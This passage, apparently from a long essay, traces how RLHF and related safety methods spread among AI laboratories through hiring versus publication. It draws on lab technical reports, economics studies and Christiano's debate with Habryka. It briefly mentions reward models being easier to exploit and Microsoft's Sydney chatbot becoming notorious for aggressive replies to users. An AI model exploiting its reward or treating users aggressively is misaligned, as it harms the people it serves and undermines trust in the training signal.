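Meta used human judgments published by its competitors, as well as a published formula. It first trained its reward models on public comparisons, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, while its own annotators were still working. It trained the final safety model on data that included all of Anthropic's roughly 44,000 comparisons about harm.

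Meta still had to learn some practical lessons itself. It found that a few thousand carefully written example answers worked better than millions of ready-made ones, and that models differed markedly depending on which company supplied the annotators. Meta also collected new comparisons every week, because a reward model can quickly become less accurate as the assistant changes. The 2017 team had collected judgments throughout training for the same reason.

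"Llama 2" came out 16 months after the InstructGPT paper, so Meta was somewhat late, as the hiring explanation predicts. But Meta describes its chat model as the result of several months of research. Most of the delay probably came before Meta began that work, when it had less reason to want a chatbot.

Alibaba was still using human comparisons in 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward model, trained on human preferences, that gives each reply a single score. Alibaba also used fixed rules to check answers and had another language model compare replies with a reference answer.

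DeepSeek has moved further from the 2017 method. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), it kept a reward model for helpfulness but had one of its own language models judge the replies instead of people. It averaged four judgments of each pair of replies and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear enough difference. Anthropic had described a similar substitution in "Constitutional AI" (2022). By June 2026 DeepSeek had dropped the separate reward model too. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model in training uses written criteria to judge its own answers on tasks that are hard to check, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answers. DeepSeek reports better results with only a small set of human annotations, but a model that judges its own answers may miss the mistakes it tends to make.

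According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai combines fixed rules, trained reward models and language-model judges, because reward models are easier to exploit and the judges are less consistent. It also trains on answers written by human experts to keep the model's style from becoming wordy and formulaic.

None of these companies needed to hire one of the six, but they were not isolated from the laboratories that had. A company can learn things from a competitor's products that it has not learned from the competitor's papers or former staff. Z.ai, for example, chose training problems that its previous model rarely solved but that stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

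*Pathways to AGI* (2026) makes the opposite case, that one way knowledge spread was through people moving between laboratories. It traces the intellectual lineage of nearly every significant frontier model through OpenAI, which had itself recruited heavily from Google Brain. Its evidence includes a network diagram of jobs, collaborations and investments, which shows which organisations were connected but not what they learned from each other. The argument fits Anthropic well, but it fits the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI much less well because, according to Fortune (2026), they built competitive models without competing for the same pool of talent.

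### What OpenAI and DeepMind could still do

If the method depended on its authors, a laboratory should have lost it when they left. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) described how Geoffrey Irving, who started a larger team for language models in 2018, was succeeded as leader of OpenAI's human feedback work by Christiano himself and then by Leike. The effort to put the method into products became a separate team, led by Ryan Lowe.

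OpenAI still published InstructGPT and released ChatGPT in 2022, although Leike's arrival makes this an imperfect test.

The departures of 2024 provide a cleaner test. From Leike's resignation in May 2024 until Christiano joined the board in September 2026, none of the six held a position at OpenAI. Yet in January 2026 Leike judged GPT-5.2 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's best model. OpenAI also kept publishing techniques, and DeepSeek credits a 2025 OpenAI publication with one of the two methods that stabilised its training of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters. OpenAI could still train models with human feedback after losing the Superalignment team.

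DeepMind kept using human feedback after Leike left, in Sparrow in 2022 and Gemini in 2023. But Legg and Martic were still there, and Irving had brought experience from OpenAI. DeepMind is therefore good evidence that a laboratory keeps the method when an author leaves, but Meta is better evidence that a laboratory can learn it without hiring an author.

### Research on hiring and knowledge

Economists have studied the same question in other industries. Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, measured how often firms cited a new recruit's earlier patents before and after the move, and compared that change with the change in citations to similar patents by other inventors. Without this comparison, a firm that was already becoming interested in the subject might seem to have learned about it from the recruit.

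The hiring firms' use of the recruit's earlier inventions rose by about 202% in a previous version of the study and 219% in the published version, *Recruiting for Ideas* (2011). If a firm would otherwise have cited these patents ten times, a 202% increase means about 30 citations. Singh and Agrawal attribute almost half of the increase to recruits using their own ideas, so colleagues account for about ten of the 20 extra citations.

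Patents are public, so this result suggests that publication does not make hiring unnecessary. Firms evidently overlook or neglect useful published ideas until someone who knows those ideas joins them. The study counts citations, though, and a firm can cite an invention it cannot reproduce.

*The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Across Time and Space* (2011), by Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, used a sample of 9,483 elite life scientists to follow citations to work published or patented before a scientist changed institution. Researchers near the new institution cited the earlier papers markedly more after the move, while those near the old one cited them about as often as before. The result for patents was different. Azoulay told MIT News that "firms will forget", and new technologies in the old location drew on the scientist's work significantly less after the move.

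AI laboratories are companies, but for years they published their methods much as academics do, and RLHF spread partly through people and partly through publications. Before ChatGPT, the best-known assistants trained this way came from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, all of which employed people who had co-written the 2017 paper. Singh and Agrawal's result would lead us to expect this for an idea that outsiders could easily neglect. After ChatGPT, companies could see that the method mattered without hiring someone to tell them, and those with enough money for annotators or a good enough model could follow the papers. OpenAI also retained the method, since it kept experienced staff and was about to build a product on it.

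Hiring may matter more if laboratories publish less, because a competitor that can't read about a method has to rediscover it, hire someone who knows it, or steal it. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, mentions an April 2025 Financial Times report that DeepMind had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on some of them.

### Who is moving now

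The best recent figures on staff moving between laboratories come from Zeki Data, a British data-intelligence company that shared them exclusively with Fortune. Zeki has an interest in making such data look valuable. It used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies, and may have missed some people in these roles.

Of those who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left, but in the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. These ratios partly reflect growth, since Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152% a year, compared with 27% at DeepMind. A company that more than doubles every year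 will hire far more people than it loses, even if its staff are no happier than those elsewhere.

SignalFire, a venture capital firm, found an even more lopsided pattern in 2025. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. SignalFire acknowledged that some of this was expected, because Anthropic was "the hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff. SignalFire also uses its employment data to help companies it has invested in recruit (SignalFire, 2026), so it isn't a neutral observer.

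Four of the 2017 paper's six authors have left the laboratory where they did the work, which is not unusual. By Zeki's count, so have 13 of the 29 researchers who wrote the paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The data show where people went, but not what they taught their new colleagues. Nolan reports salaries more typical of professional athletes, which companies probably wouldn't pay if the published papers contained everything they needed. They may be paying for knowledge of unpublished methods, practical skill or talent.

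### Christiano's defence of the work

Christiano published his essay on 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He argued that the simplest plausible ways to align AI involve people judging its actions and training it to take the actions they rate highly. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought such judgments were too expensive, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with them. He worked on RLHF to remove this practical objection and get people working on those problems, such as how to judge work that people can't evaluate alone.

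He also thought researchers learn more from testing a basic solution than from arguing about how it might fail. More ambitious proposals, including Leike's recursive reward modelling, need the same ingredients. But he did not think all RLHF research was worthwhile, and wanted each project to address a real alignment failure.

His account also shows why having an author on staff wasn't enough. In 2017 he considered using a program to supply the feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. That summer he and Alec Radford tried the method on language models that predated the Transformer, and the results didn't justify a larger attempt. Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but such projects took about two and a half times as long as he expected. OpenAI's team also needed better language models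 and new software to train them.

Critics argued that RLHF had made AI more profitable and so brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that imitating good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway when it mattered commercially. In a footnote he added later, he estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by "a few tenths of a percent" between 2017 and 2020, which could have brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days). He called these figures wild guesses.

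His claim about imitation is in some tension with a 2020 paper he had co-written, in which a summarising model trained on human feedback clearly beat an imitation model ten times its size. But summarising differs from conversation, so the result doesn't settle how much RLHF contributed to ChatGPT.

Oliver Habryka objected most persistently in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano attributed more of ChatGPT's effect to the free and convenient chat interface, improvements in the underlying model, and the public not having noticed how good language models already were.

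Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the amount of investment than they first seemed to. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that, but estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by only one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected more of the new money to go directly into building AGI and worried about a race between Google and Microsoft.

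Weeks later, Habryka found apparent new evidence in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, which became notorious for its aggressive replies. He cited a guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF and argued that, if so, the method made the difference between a product a company could sell and one it couldn't. Others blamed poor training data, pointing out that earlier models without RLHF didn't repeat themselves as Sydney did. One commenter suggested that RLHF might do more to prevent bad replies than to improve good ones. That seems a sensible compromise, and it would make the method more valuable to a large company than one would infer from average quality scores.

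Habryka also doubted that other companies would have developed RLHF without Christiano and his colleagues. He wrote that Anthropic, which had much the same people, was the only capabilities-focused laboratory besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system. He overlooked Sparrow, though Irving's role there partly supports his point. He said that a team with no such connection to Christiano would be better evidence, and Meta came close to providing it six months later. But Meta acted after ChatGPT's success, so its work shows how easily RLHF spread once people wanted it and does not tell us when anyone else would have developed it.

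Another reader pointed out that if companies would have adopted RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had done little good as well as little harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and differently matters. But he conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well with GPT-3, and that the methods he hoped to build on RLHF needed models about 100 times larger than he had expected. Researchers could therefore have waited, which is the most damaging criticism because the head start was his main reason for doing the work. He thought the better case against safety researchers was that they had helped to train large language models at all, which applies more directly to Amodei and Brown's work on GPT-3 than to RLHF.

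### What spread and how

Of the five items in the table, the reward-modelling plan depended most on its authors. Each of the three laboratories that made it a major research programme employed at least one of them, whereas RLHF and safety frameworks spread well beyond the six.

Brown and his colleagues gave Anthropic an early start in large-scale training, but others acquired the skill through their own experiments. When DeepSeek trained its 2026 model, the error sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier saved version helped only for a while. Its engineers prevented the jumps by capping extreme values, as OpenAI had done, and by using slightly older parameters to decide which parts of the network should handle each token. They did not fully understand why these remedies worked, but they published both, so other laboratories can copy them without hiring anyone from DeepSeek.

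| What spread | Who published it | Who adopted it | Was one of the six there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017; OpenAI's language versions, 2019 to 2022 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba | Yes at the first three; no at Meta or Alibaba |
| Reward-modelling plan | DeepMind, 2018 | DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes: Legg and Martic at DeepMind, Leike at all three in turn |
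| Safety frameworks | Anthropic and ARC Evals, 2023 | Twelve companies by early 2026 | Yes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind; no at the other nine |
| Pre-release evaluation | OpenAI and ARC Evals, 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic, the US and British government institutes | Yes, except at the British institute |
| Large-scale training skill | OpenAI, in part, 2020 | Anthropic, DeepMind, Nvidia and Microsoft, DeepSeek | Brown and Amodei at Anthropic; Legg and Martic at DeepMind, though neither had worked on GPT-3; none at the others |
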